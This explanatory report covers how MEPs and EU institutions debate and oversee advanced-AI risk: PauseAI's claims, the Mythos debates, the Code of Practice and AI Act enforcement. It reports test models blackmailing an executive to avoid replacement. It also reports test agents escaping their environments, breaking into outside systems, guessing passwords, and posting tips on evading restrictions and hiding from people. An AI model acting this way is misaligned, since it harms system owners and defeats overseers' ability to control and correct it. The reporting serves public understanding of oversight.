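A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds superintelligence must put the risk of extinction, if it is built, at 10 per cent, the bottom of Russell's range. This makes his claim more plausible but does not confirm it, because AI Impacts did not ask researchers for that conditional estimate. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted for the survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey also predates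 the most capable current models, so opinions may have changed.

Other forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Such forecasts are hard to score, since no one would survive extinction to check them. The disagreement still matters to MEPs, who would not have learned of it from Russell's figure.

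Russell also said that eight out of ten top AI researchers are convinced that AGI will lead to a loss of control. PauseAI gives no source for this claim. It is hard to reconcile with the median answer of 10 per cent to the survey question about control, unless "top" refers to a few particular people. In that case, MEPs would need to know who they are.

Fournes claimed that most researchers at the leading AI companies expect AGI within two to five years, but he cited no poll of them. Several company heads have given dates in that range, though their staff may not agree. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey, who worked across the whole field, gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060, and forecasts that move by 13 years in one year are a poor basis for any confident date.

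Russell had better evidence for saying that AI systems have been willing to lie and blackmail to preserve themselves. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers handled e-mail at a fictional company. When the models read that an executive planned to replace them, many threatened to reveal his affair. The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Russell's example of launching nuclear weapons is weaker. Language models have chosen nuclear strikes in simulated war games, but in the best-known of these they were playing governments in a conflict, not protecting their own existence.

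PauseAI also compared the risk of extinction with a one in ten million chance of a meltdown at a nuclear power plant. It gives no period for that chance, which engineers normally estimate per reactor per year. Five power reactors have suffered major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2,500 times PauseAI's figure, which can only be an estimate for the safest modern designs. PauseAI's argument still holds, because a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be far greater than any risk a regulator would accept at a power plant.

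The clearest error came from an MEP, Benifei, whom PauseAI quotes as saying that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicts AI will replace 60 per cent of roles in advanced economies. IMF staff estimated in January 2024 that about 60 per cent of jobs there are exposed to AI, meaning that it could do or change a substantial part of the work. They judged that AI is more likely to help workers in jobs that make up 27 per cent of employment, such as those of judges and surgeons. In another 33 per cent, including much clerical work, it is more likely to take over tasks and reduce demand for labour. They did not forecast that all the jobs in this second group would disappear.

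Uuk's evidence on employment was an anecdote. He reported that a spokesperson at an AI company's workshop had said the company would never again hire entry-level staff. He also predicted that managerial skills would no longer be needed in four years, which nobody can check before 2030.

### Could the EU pause AI without the United States?

Fournes also had to explain why MEPs should act when the US government rejects global governance of AI. He argued that if enough countries build a framework, reluctant powers will eventually be unable to ignore it. One of his two precedents was the Paris climate agreement, which he said governments had built despite years of American resistance. The United States did resist earlier climate treaties, but it helped negotiate the Paris agreement in 2015 and joined it before withdrawing. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the EU could agree on a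 pause without American help.

His other precedent, the EU's data protection law, did change business practices worldwide without American participation. It worked because it applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, and few companies wanted to give up that market. A pause on training would lack this leverage over a company that trains a model abroad and uses it only internally. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models have the same gap.

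Fournes's argument about hardware was stronger. The most advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Refusing to export the machines would limit new computing capacity even for companies that sell nothing in Europe. But machines already delivered would keep making chips. The Dutch government also decides on most export licences, so campaigners who rely on this argument may achieve more in The Hague than in Parliament.

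### How scientific advice reaches MEPs without a campaigner

MEPs can also read research summaries that no campaign group commissioned. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and for which some 30 governments, the EU and the United Nations nominated advisers. The report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, but does not recommend policies. PauseAI cited the February 2026 edition as confirming that advanced AI poses risks "ranging from severe to catastrophic", although the web version of PauseAI's text linked to the January 2025 edition. That earlier edition was more cautious about loss of control. It reported that some experts consider it implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group considers it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

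Bengio has also had a more direct way to shape EU rules, as chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. There he could help write what companies should do about dangerous abilities. The Commission organised the drafting, so MEPs had no vote on the code. A scientist who wants a particular safeguard may find such a group more useful than any speech in Parliament.

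Parliament's research service answers questions from MEPs and publishes briefings and longer studies. These give an MEP's assistant definitions and references to use when drafting an amendment, which a speaker's warning rarely does. The studies carry a notice that they do not represent Parliament's official position, so campaigners are wrong to quote them as Parliament's view, just as they are when they quote a hosted event that way.

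The working group of MEPs that monitors the AI Act also invites people with direct knowledge of the rules. According to the European Parliament, the group heard at one meeting from the people who drafted a code on labelling AI-generated content, then from Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, on the Digital Omnibus. The group reports back to committee on video, as it did on 25 February 2026, two days after PauseAI's conference.

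### Who gets invited and who is left out

To speak at a hearing, an expert generally needs at least one political group to propose or support them. The procedure is not very transparent. In March 2025 the constitutional affairs committee invited the law professor Alberto Alemanno to a hearing on electoral law and told him that the groups' coordinators had endorsed him. Hours later its staff said they had only been checking whether he was available. The Good Lobby's *How the EU Parliament selects its experts* (2025) blames the committee's chair, Sven Simon, for overriding the coordinators. Alemanno founded The Good Lobby, so its version is partisan. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but it suggests that an outsider may be unable to find out who decided whether to invite an expert, or why.

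This procedure favours people who already know a group's staff and whose views suit one of the parties. A researcher who wants strict rules for the largest models and almost none for the rest may not appeal to any group in particular. Hosted events don't go through the coordinators, but they can be more one-sided. None of the seven people PauseAI quotes from its conference doubted that advanced AI might be catastrophic, and none represented a company that builds it. No speaker at STOA's 2025 workshop represented an AI safety organisation.

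MEPs did not get to hear specialists challenge each other on loss of control at either event, though two events are too few to prove a pattern. They did at STOA's 2017 workshop, where Olle Häggström and Peter Bentley disagreed in front of the same audience. A committee could do the same by inviting Russell together with a computer scientist who thinks his estimate is far too high, and asking both what evidence would change their minds.

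## Where do MEPs and political groups disagree about advanced AI?

MEPs disagree about how strictly to regulate advanced AI and about what makes it dangerous. Some fear that people will lose control of it. Others are more concerned with the harm AI already does to people's rights and work, with the cost of regulation to European companies, or with Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models. Many MEPs hold several of these views at once, and none of Parliament's eight political groups is united behind just one.

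### Binding limits on dangerous AI

Brando Benifei, who called loss of control a real threat at PauseAI's meeting in February 2026, had earlier signed an international appeal on AI, as had Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 22 September 2025. They wanted governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI too harmful to permit under any circumstances. Armangau's *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* reports that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the appeal, including ten Nobel laureates and a co-founder of OpenAI. The backers hoped that a UN resolution would be under way by the end of 2026 and that treaty talks could then start.

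The signatories named loss of human control as a threat alongside engineered pandemics, disinformation and human rights abuses. They suggested that AI should not launch nuclear attacks, conduct mass surveillance or impersonate humans, but did not settle on a list of prohibitions. None of these examples requires superintelligence, and someone who cares only about privacy could have signed because of the one on surveillance. The two MEPs' signatures are therefore weak evidence of what they think about extinction. The EU also could not impose the nuclear ban on its own, because the AI Act excludes military uses.

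In a plenary debate on 22 October 2026, Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like past arms control treaties. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), he wanted binding rules that include the United States and China, building on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative behind the 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. China is not in the G7, so it would have to accept a starting point it did not help write.

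In the same debate Axel Voss, of the EPP, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market, notification of incidents and liability for harm. This contrasts sharply with his 2017 proposal to delete the warning about human survival from the robotics resolution, and with his committee's 2022 report, which played down superintelligence. He may still think extinction unlikely, since testing and liability also help against ordinary harms. The nuclear comparison also has a practical weakness, because inspectors can weigh uranium but an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Inspectors would probably have to monitor large data centres and rely on companies to let them examine the models inside.

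Other MEPs accept the danger but think the EU already has the law it needs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI developers believe their models could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group who leads Parliament's AI working group with Benifei, replied that the EU had legislated for exactly this scenario in the AI Act. Benifei also pointed to the Act's duties on systemic risk and wanted the EU to enforce them fully, according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți*, which retells a Politico report. This is consistent with his support for red lines, because the Act's duties do not apply to a company that keeps its model out of the EU.

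A week after Coxon's warning, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told MEPs that she supported calls from AI companies to slow down, as Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports. MEPs' reactions were mixed. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). On 12 November MEPs voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that asks, among many other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Much of the text concerns elections, public administration and Parliament's own use of AI, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, so the vote does not show how many MEPs would support such an agreement by itself.

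### Present harm to rights and work

The 2022 report by Voss's committee remains Parliament's clearest statement that present harms should take priority over hypothetical ones. In 2026, MEPs who stressed present harms mostly raised them together with newer dangers. In February, Benifei spoke about both jobs and loss of control. In October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, objected to proposals that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, and in the same speech called for a global forum on AI with the United States and China. Marc Botenga, a Belgian member of The Left, accused the EU during a debate about Mythos of having financed makers of spyware used "against our journalists".

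Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told the plenary in October that "the problem is not the technology" but AI companies "being reckless by chasing corporate greed". She wants them to pay for damage, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would. Her demand concerns products already in use, but having to pay for damage would also give companies a reason to keep their experimental systems contained.

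Her colleague Alexandra Geese worries about the environment as well. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP*, she called AI "a serious threat to our sustainability goals" because of the energy it consumes, and argued that Europe should build its own data centres because US companies could not be trusted to obey its environmental laws. In October she told the plenary that AI "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about advanced AI and called for a slower pace. She also cited warnings from former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so she was objecting to leaving the rules to companies, not to the idea that advanced AI is dangerous.

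### Regulation and competitiveness

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, negotiated the AI Omnibus for Parliament with McNamara. The AI Omnibus is the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act. Soares reports that in the October debate Kokalari complained that Europe's AI companies were losing ground to American and Chinese rivals, and said that Greens and Socialists, who wanted more rules, lived on a "different planet". She argued that to shape global rules, "we must also lead in developing AI". The EU's data protection law is a counterexample, since it influenced rules abroad even though Europe did not lead the internet industry. Her argument is stronger for models that companies use only internally, because EU market rules hardly apply to them.

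Voss and Kokalari belong to the same group but made nearly opposite demands on the same day. Von der Leyen's centrist allies also disagreed that month over liability for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Complaints about regulation are more common further to the right. Beata Szydło, a former Polish prime minister who sits with the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), said in May 2026 that too many rules had "paralyzed the economy and European industry". She accepted in the same speech that cyberattacks make some rules necessary, according to the ECR Group's *Europe must strengthen cybersecurity without repeating the mistakes of overregulation*. Diego Solier, also of the ECR, was less compromising, saying "Regulation is not what we need", as quoted in The European Conservative's *Europe’s Cyber Wake-Up*.

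The foundation attached to Patriots for Europe, a nationalist group that includes France's National Rally and Hungary's Fidesz, held a conference on AI in Brussels on 30 September 2025, eight days after the launch of the red-lines appeal. The conference, titled "The Risk of Missing Out", was about whether the EU's approach to regulation was holding Europe back. The speakers included five MEPs: András László, who heads the foundation, Anders Vistisen, Virginie Joron, Hermann Tertsch and Tom Vandendriessche. The Patriots for Europe Foundation's *The Risk of Missing Out* (2025) names them but doesn't report what each one argued, so the title is the best evidence of the conference's position.

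The case against strict rules treats delay as a danger too. If strict rules keep a useful medical program off the market for two years, patients lose two years of its benefits, and if European start-ups move abroad, the EU has fewer companies to regulate and tax. These harms are real, and legislators can already observe some of them, unlike human extinction. But a country that falls behind can usually catch up later, though with some loss. The argument is therefore better suited to rules for everyday products than to precautions against an irreversible disaster.

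### The committee debate on Mythos, 6 May 2026

In May 2026 MEPs held two debates about Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had released only to selected organisations. Both debates focused largely on Europe's dependence on foreign companies.

The internal market committee held the first discussion, on 6 May, because it was due to give an opinion on the Commission's proposed changes to the Cybersecurity Act. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity and AI safety in focus at European Parliament discussion* describes the aim as examining how that law and the AI Act apply in practice to AI systems that pose security risks. Anthropic declined to attend, and members from Renew and The Left complained about its absence. The company sent a representative in July.

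Most speakers worried about people using AI to attack Europe. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian member of Renew, warned of large attacks on hospitals and banks and asked for "clear rules". Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, doubted that the EU had the money and skills to build language models for its own protection. Her Spanish colleague José Cepeda pointed out that the AI Act does not cover military systems. Leïla Chaibi of The Left thought EU law might not be able to cope with open-source models of similar ability, which developers in China and elsewhere could release within six to twelve months. Officials cannot effectively withdraw such a model from the market once anyone can download it.

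Gheorghe Piperea, a Romanian member of the ECR, came closest to describing an AI that causes harm by itself. He feared that a system like Mythos might hallucinate, or present something false as fact, and "create non-existent conflicts". Such an error by an unreliable system differs from the loss of control that safety researchers fear most, in which a capable system deliberately works around the people overseeing it.

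The Commission's officials replied that the law was adequate and that the EU now had to apply it. Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general, said the existing framework was "designed to be future-proof", though she conceded that talks on the Cybersecurity Act might reveal gaps, including on AI. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said that from 2 August, three months after the debate, her staff could request information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases they could also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

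Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of Renew, said most of the risk came from "legacy software", old programs that organisations still run, and he wanted the Commission to tell companies how to get rid of them. According to Agence Europe, Hans de Vries of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, agreed that old systems were a problem and added that models like Mythos could help businesses repair the flaws they find.

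### The plenary debate of 19 May 2026

Renew asked for the plenary debate that followed in Strasbourg, and all eight groups took part. The Council of the European Union's *DEBATES taken by the Presidency on behalf of the Council* (2026) lists the debate's official title as "EU cybersecurity and preparedness in view of advanced AI systems", which steered speakers towards attacks and defences. The table draws on Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, Renew's demands in *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), and the ECR's own statement.

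| Group | What its speakers asked for | Danger they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | A strategy against AI-powered cyber threats; priority for European companies; business with US technology companies only on reciprocal terms | Cyberattack and dependence |
| Socialists and Democrats | Investment in cybersecurity, cloud computing and critical infrastructure; "equivalent firepower" to Mythos | Cyberattack and dependence |
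| Patriots for Europe | Money for protecting infrastructure, security testing and practical exercises | Cyberattack |
| ECR | European AI models, cloud services and computing power; security rules that do not stifle industry | Cyberattack and falling behind |
| Renew | An AI cybersecurity strategy; faster application of existing law; an EU language model; certified security tools | Cyberattack and dependence |
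| Greens | Access to Mythos "at any cost"; a single cybersecurity market; a "European AI defence shield" | Dependence |
| The Left | An AI cybersecurity strategy; supervision of access to models that can attack; investment in companies like Mistral | Cyberattack, dependence and spyware |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations, the group furthest to the right | Investment in European companies | Weak security in the EU's own digital services |

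Agreement across political groups was unusually broad. Both Conservatives and Greens wanted European models, and four groups asked for a dedicated strategy in almost the same words. Croatian Social Democrat Romana Jerković Kraljić called systems like Mythos a new weapon of geopolitical power, and Sunčana Glavak, a Croatian MEP from the EPP, wanted a more technologically sovereign Europe, tportal reported.

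MEPs disagreed more about who should do the work. *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up* describes the right as wanting national industries to lead, with less regulation, and the left as wanting new EU agencies and stronger central coordination. The outlet sympathises with the right and mocks the left's proposals, and it divides the two sides too neatly. For example, Groothuis, a liberal from a centre-right party, wanted to turn ENISA into a task force for AI cybersecurity. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist, would fit the division better. In a plenary speech on AI security reported by Fakti.bg, he called for the AI Office to become a full EU agency.

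Some MEPs also asked for access to Mythos. Van Sparrentak wanted Europe to be able to use such systems to find its own weaknesses before attackers do, according to NL Times. The access Sioli had promised the committee was for officials who evaluate a model's dangers, and would not let a hospital in Utrecht, for example, check its own software. Europeans had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill for that, so Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to obtain the model.

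Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, acknowledged that new models find security flaws at "an unprecedented rate" and make sophisticated attacks easier, but said EU law "already provides us with the legal framework and operational tools". She cited the AI Act; NIS2, a directive that imposes security duties on operators of essential services; and the revised Cybersecurity Act, which Parliament and Council had yet to agree on. She promised a list of actions within weeks. For the Council, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna emphasised cooperation with industry, greater technological autonomy and the Commission's powers from August. The action plan Virkkunen presented on 7 July consisted mostly of recommendations, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

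Few of the requests could be met in the time MEPs said Europe had. Groothuis thought it had "a few months at most" to build its own systems, but a new EU law normally takes more than a year, and no European company could be expected to match Mythos in a few months. Replacing old software, as Groothuis had urged on 6 May, would help sooner than most of what the groups demanded but would do little to make Europe less dependent.

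None of the speakers Agence Europe quotes from either debate described an AI system escaping its developer's control. Most are quoted for only a sentence or two, so someone may have mentioned it, but it was clearly not the focus. That makes sense because the debates took place before July, when agents built on OpenAI's technology escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In May, Lagodinsky asked for "European AI defence troops" and a shield that used technology from companies like Mistral. By October, he was citing reports of escaping agents as a reason for stronger safeguards. His demands are compatible but could conflict, because a European company racing to match Mythos would be building the kind of system that a restraint treaty is meant to limit.

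### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think that legislators should spend less time on catastrophic risk of any kind. A committee has limited time for AI, and a warning about human extinction attracts more attention than a faulty program in a benefits office. Yet the Dutch tax authority ruined lives when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in part with the help of a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The critics argue that if MEPs spend their time on superintelligence, the next scandal of this kind will go unnoticed for longer.

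The critics also suspect that companies warn about their future products to advertise how powerful they will be and to direct legislators towards rules that don't burden them today. OpenAI gave this suspicion some support when it lobbied for lighter duties on its existing systems in 2022 and called for licences for more powerful ones in 2023. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made a related argument in their March 2023 reply to the pause letter. They argued that the harm comes from what companies do now, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power, and that talk of a future apocalypse diverts attention from it.

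The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about AI catastrophe makes the public less concerned about present harms. In experiments published in 2025, they showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the claim that one worry displaces the other among the public. It is weaker evidence about Parliament, where an agenda may have room for only one of the two subjects even if every member cares about both.

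A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Coxon had already left Anthropic when he gave his warning, and the former employees whom Geese cited were complaining about their old employers. Legislators who distrust Amodei's motives can still want outsiders to test his company's models.

### Duties that serve both concerns

A common reply to the critics is that testing, incident reporting and outside audits guard against both kinds of harm, so MEPs do not have to choose. Voss proposed testing and incident reporting in October.

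The AI Act's definition of a serious incident supports this reply. It covers death and serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so it applies to both a discriminatory program and an AI agent that shuts down a power grid. It fits near misses less well because it requires that harm has occurred. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and is caught before doing any damage might not count, although this is the kind of incident a safety researcher would most want to know about.

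Biased recruitment programs and models that evade shutdown also require different tests, even when the same duty covers both. To test a recruitment program for bias, an auditor needs the records of thousands of applicants to compare who was rejected. To test whether a model would evade shutdown, an engineer gives it tools and an opportunity to do so in a sealed environment, preferably before release. A company could carry out either test thoroughly and learn nothing about the other problem.

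### Where the two concerns compete

Few people can do both kinds of test well. The AI Act eases the competition for staff by dividing enforcement. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as recruitment programs, so work on loss of control in Brussels does not normally take specialists away from a discrimination case in Lisbon. But the AI Office and national authorities both need people who understand AI, and companies can usually pay those people more. A government that funds one level of enforcement generously may also have less to spend on the other. Vigenin's proposal for a full agency would increase the supply of specialists only if it came with new money.

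The AI Act's timetable also puts rules for the most capable models ahead of rules for present harms. The Commission's powers over providers of those models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so job applicants must wait longer for protection from biased software. The Commission justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards, and companies had lobbied for it. People who want strict rules for present harms lost more here to the argument about competitiveness than to campaigners against existential risk.

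Concerns about discrimination and loss of control conflicted most directly over the wording of the Code of Practice. Its early drafts required providers to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, published in March 2025, still required them to assess loss of control but made assessing discrimination optional. MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Virkkunen that the drafters were narrowing a law that Parliament and Council had agreed. The final code requires providers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It gives them more discretion over risks to fundamental rights, so a company with a limited evaluation budget will probably spend it on the required tests.

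## How does Parliament check that the AI Act is enforced?

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate and fine their providers. MEPs have no part in these decisions, but they can question the Commission and criticise it publicly if it does too little. They also help set its budget and can amend the law if the Commission proposes a change. MEPs have tried most of these methods since 2024, over the Code of Practice, the Digital Omnibus and the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026.

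### What MEPs can and cannot compel

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara lead the AI working group, which reports to the internal market and civil liberties committees. On 17 February 2025, for example, Benifei told the internal market committee that he still had "serious concerns" about the second draft of the Code of Practice, especially about how open developers would be about their training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. The group cannot amend a law or adopt a resolution, so it depends on the committees to act on what it learns.

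After Anthropic announced Mythos, the Polish Conservative Piotr Müller asked the Commission in a written question how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replied with staff numbers, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission had to answer but did not have to hire anyone as a result. The same limit applies to hearings such as the one on Mythos on 6 May 2026.

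Parliament's binding powers are hard to use for checking enforcement. Parliament and the Council decide how much money and how many posts the Commission gets, but the Commission largely decides how many of those posts go to the AI Office. Parliament can also sue the Commission for failing to act, but such a case would probably fail because the AI Act says only that the Commission "may" request information, evaluate models and impose fines. Neither power lets MEPs order the Commission to investigate a particular company.

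### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice spells out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for powerful models. The European Commission published the third draft on 11 March 2025 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The draft had two commitments for all providers and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

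Later that month, MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act complained in a letter to Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven MEPs signed the letter, all of them rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the Act. ANSA (2025) also quotes their complaint that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text".

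The risks that had become optional included discrimination and the spread of disinformation. Kim van Sparrentak said such risks must be assessed "without a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" (Dutch News, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the MEPs also worried that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration, which regarded the AI Act as anti-American.

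The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025.

| Point | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Providers must assess it | Providers must assess it |
| What loss of control means | People cannot oversee and control an autonomous model | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Fundamental rights | On a list of further risks that providers may consider | Providers must consider them when looking for systemic risks, but judge for themselves whether a given risk is systemic |
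| Safety and security commitments | 16 | 10 |

The MEPs therefore got part of what they wanted. Their letter may have contributed to the change on fundamental rights, but so may objections from others. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaign groups made much the same objection and added that the draft had also made it voluntary to assess the risk of AI-generated child abuse images.

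MEPs had less to do with how the Code treats loss of control, since their letter was about other risks. The final version describes loss of control more plainly and adds power-seeking to the behaviours providers should watch for, alongside deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Safety researchers, some of whom helped write the Code, had discussed all of these behaviours for years.

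According to Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome “first level of protection”*, Benifei and McNamara called the final text a "compromise" and welcomed it as a first layer of protection, but worried about how it would work in practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the text. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but it has to show in another way that it meets them.

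### The Digital Omnibus

MEPs had much more power over the AI Omnibus, because it was a bill. The Commission wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and Parliament agreed but insisted on fixed dates. MEPs adopted their negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. They also proposed a ban on AI systems that undress people in pictures without their consent. The Commission had offered companies until 2 February 2027 to put watermarks on AI-generated content, but MEPs cut this to 2 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

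In the same position, MEPs asked for the AI Office to have adequate money and equipment and enough staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies". They gave no number and left the matter to the normal budget procedure, so the clause would not have funded any new posts even if the Council had accepted it in full.

Talks with the Council on the AI Omnibus stalled in April 2026 after twelve hours. The main dispute was over products such as machinery, which already have their own safety rules. According to the EPP Group, Axel Voss, its negotiator in the civil liberties committee, argued that companies should not have to follow two sets of requirements. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, blamed the EPP and Virkkunen for the delay and called it a "German EPP coup", though this is one party's account of a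 closed meeting.

The negotiators reached a deal in May, and on 16 June MEPs approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), and its official record, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), both give these figures. Support fell from 89 per cent of the MEPs taking part to 65 per cent, almost entirely because more of them abstained.

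The final law kept Parliament's proposed dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Machinery is exempt from overlapping requirements, and the ban on undressing apps applies from 2 December 2026.

The duties for the most capable models appear to have survived unchanged. The Commission had not proposed to weaken them, so MEPs who wanted to protect them did not have to defend them. Parliament's summary of its position proposes no change to these duties, and its press release says the law keeps the Act's main provisions. The compute threshold is still 10^25 operations. When its powers began in August, the Commission still listed loss of control among the risks providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

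### The AI agents that escaped

The first serious test of those duties came from incidents that began before the Commission could fine anyone. In each, a developer was testing AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, and the agents reached systems they had no permission to enter or change. The table draws on *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, The Brussels Times, 2026), *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* (Hardwareluxx) and *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express).

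| Incident | What the agents did | Report to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems, May 2026 | Left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software | None, although the Act required one, as the Commission admitted |
| OpenAI and a German wiki, May 2026 | Had permission only to read the site, but posted about 18,000 messages on it | Received |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broke into the company's systems | OpenAI briefed officials before going public |
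| Anthropic and three organisations, disclosed in July 2026 | Used weak passwords and unprotected access points after an error left the test environment connected to the internet | Anthropic briefed officials before going public |
| Google and three companies, disclosed in September 2026 | Guessed passwords for systems that the model took to be part of the test | Not known |

Dnes.bg, citing Euronews, reports that researchers found tips on getting round restrictions and hiding from people among the messages on the German wiki. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks before the researchers published their findings. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company but would not say when. The timing matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

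McNamara responded that the Act already allowed the Commission to deal with such agents and that it should use its powers. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use these powers to obtain access to the models, run independent evaluations and make companies reduce the risks, instead of relying on companies' own reports. Both asked for more staff and money for the office.

Voss was harsher, though he and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen belong to the same national party. He thought the EU's working methods were too slow for the technology, the Commission was not properly enforcing the duty to keep control of AI models, and von der Leyen's annual speech to Parliament lacked ambition. He also wanted clearer rules on liability. *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi*, a Turkish article, retells these remarks from Politico. By the autumn of 2026,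 a Socialist, a liberal and a conservative were all making the same complaint, and none was asking for new duties on testing or control before the Commission had used the existing ones.

The Commission had already used its new powers for the first time in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. By October it had sent more than 30 requests. Virkkunen said that month that the security requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

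ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

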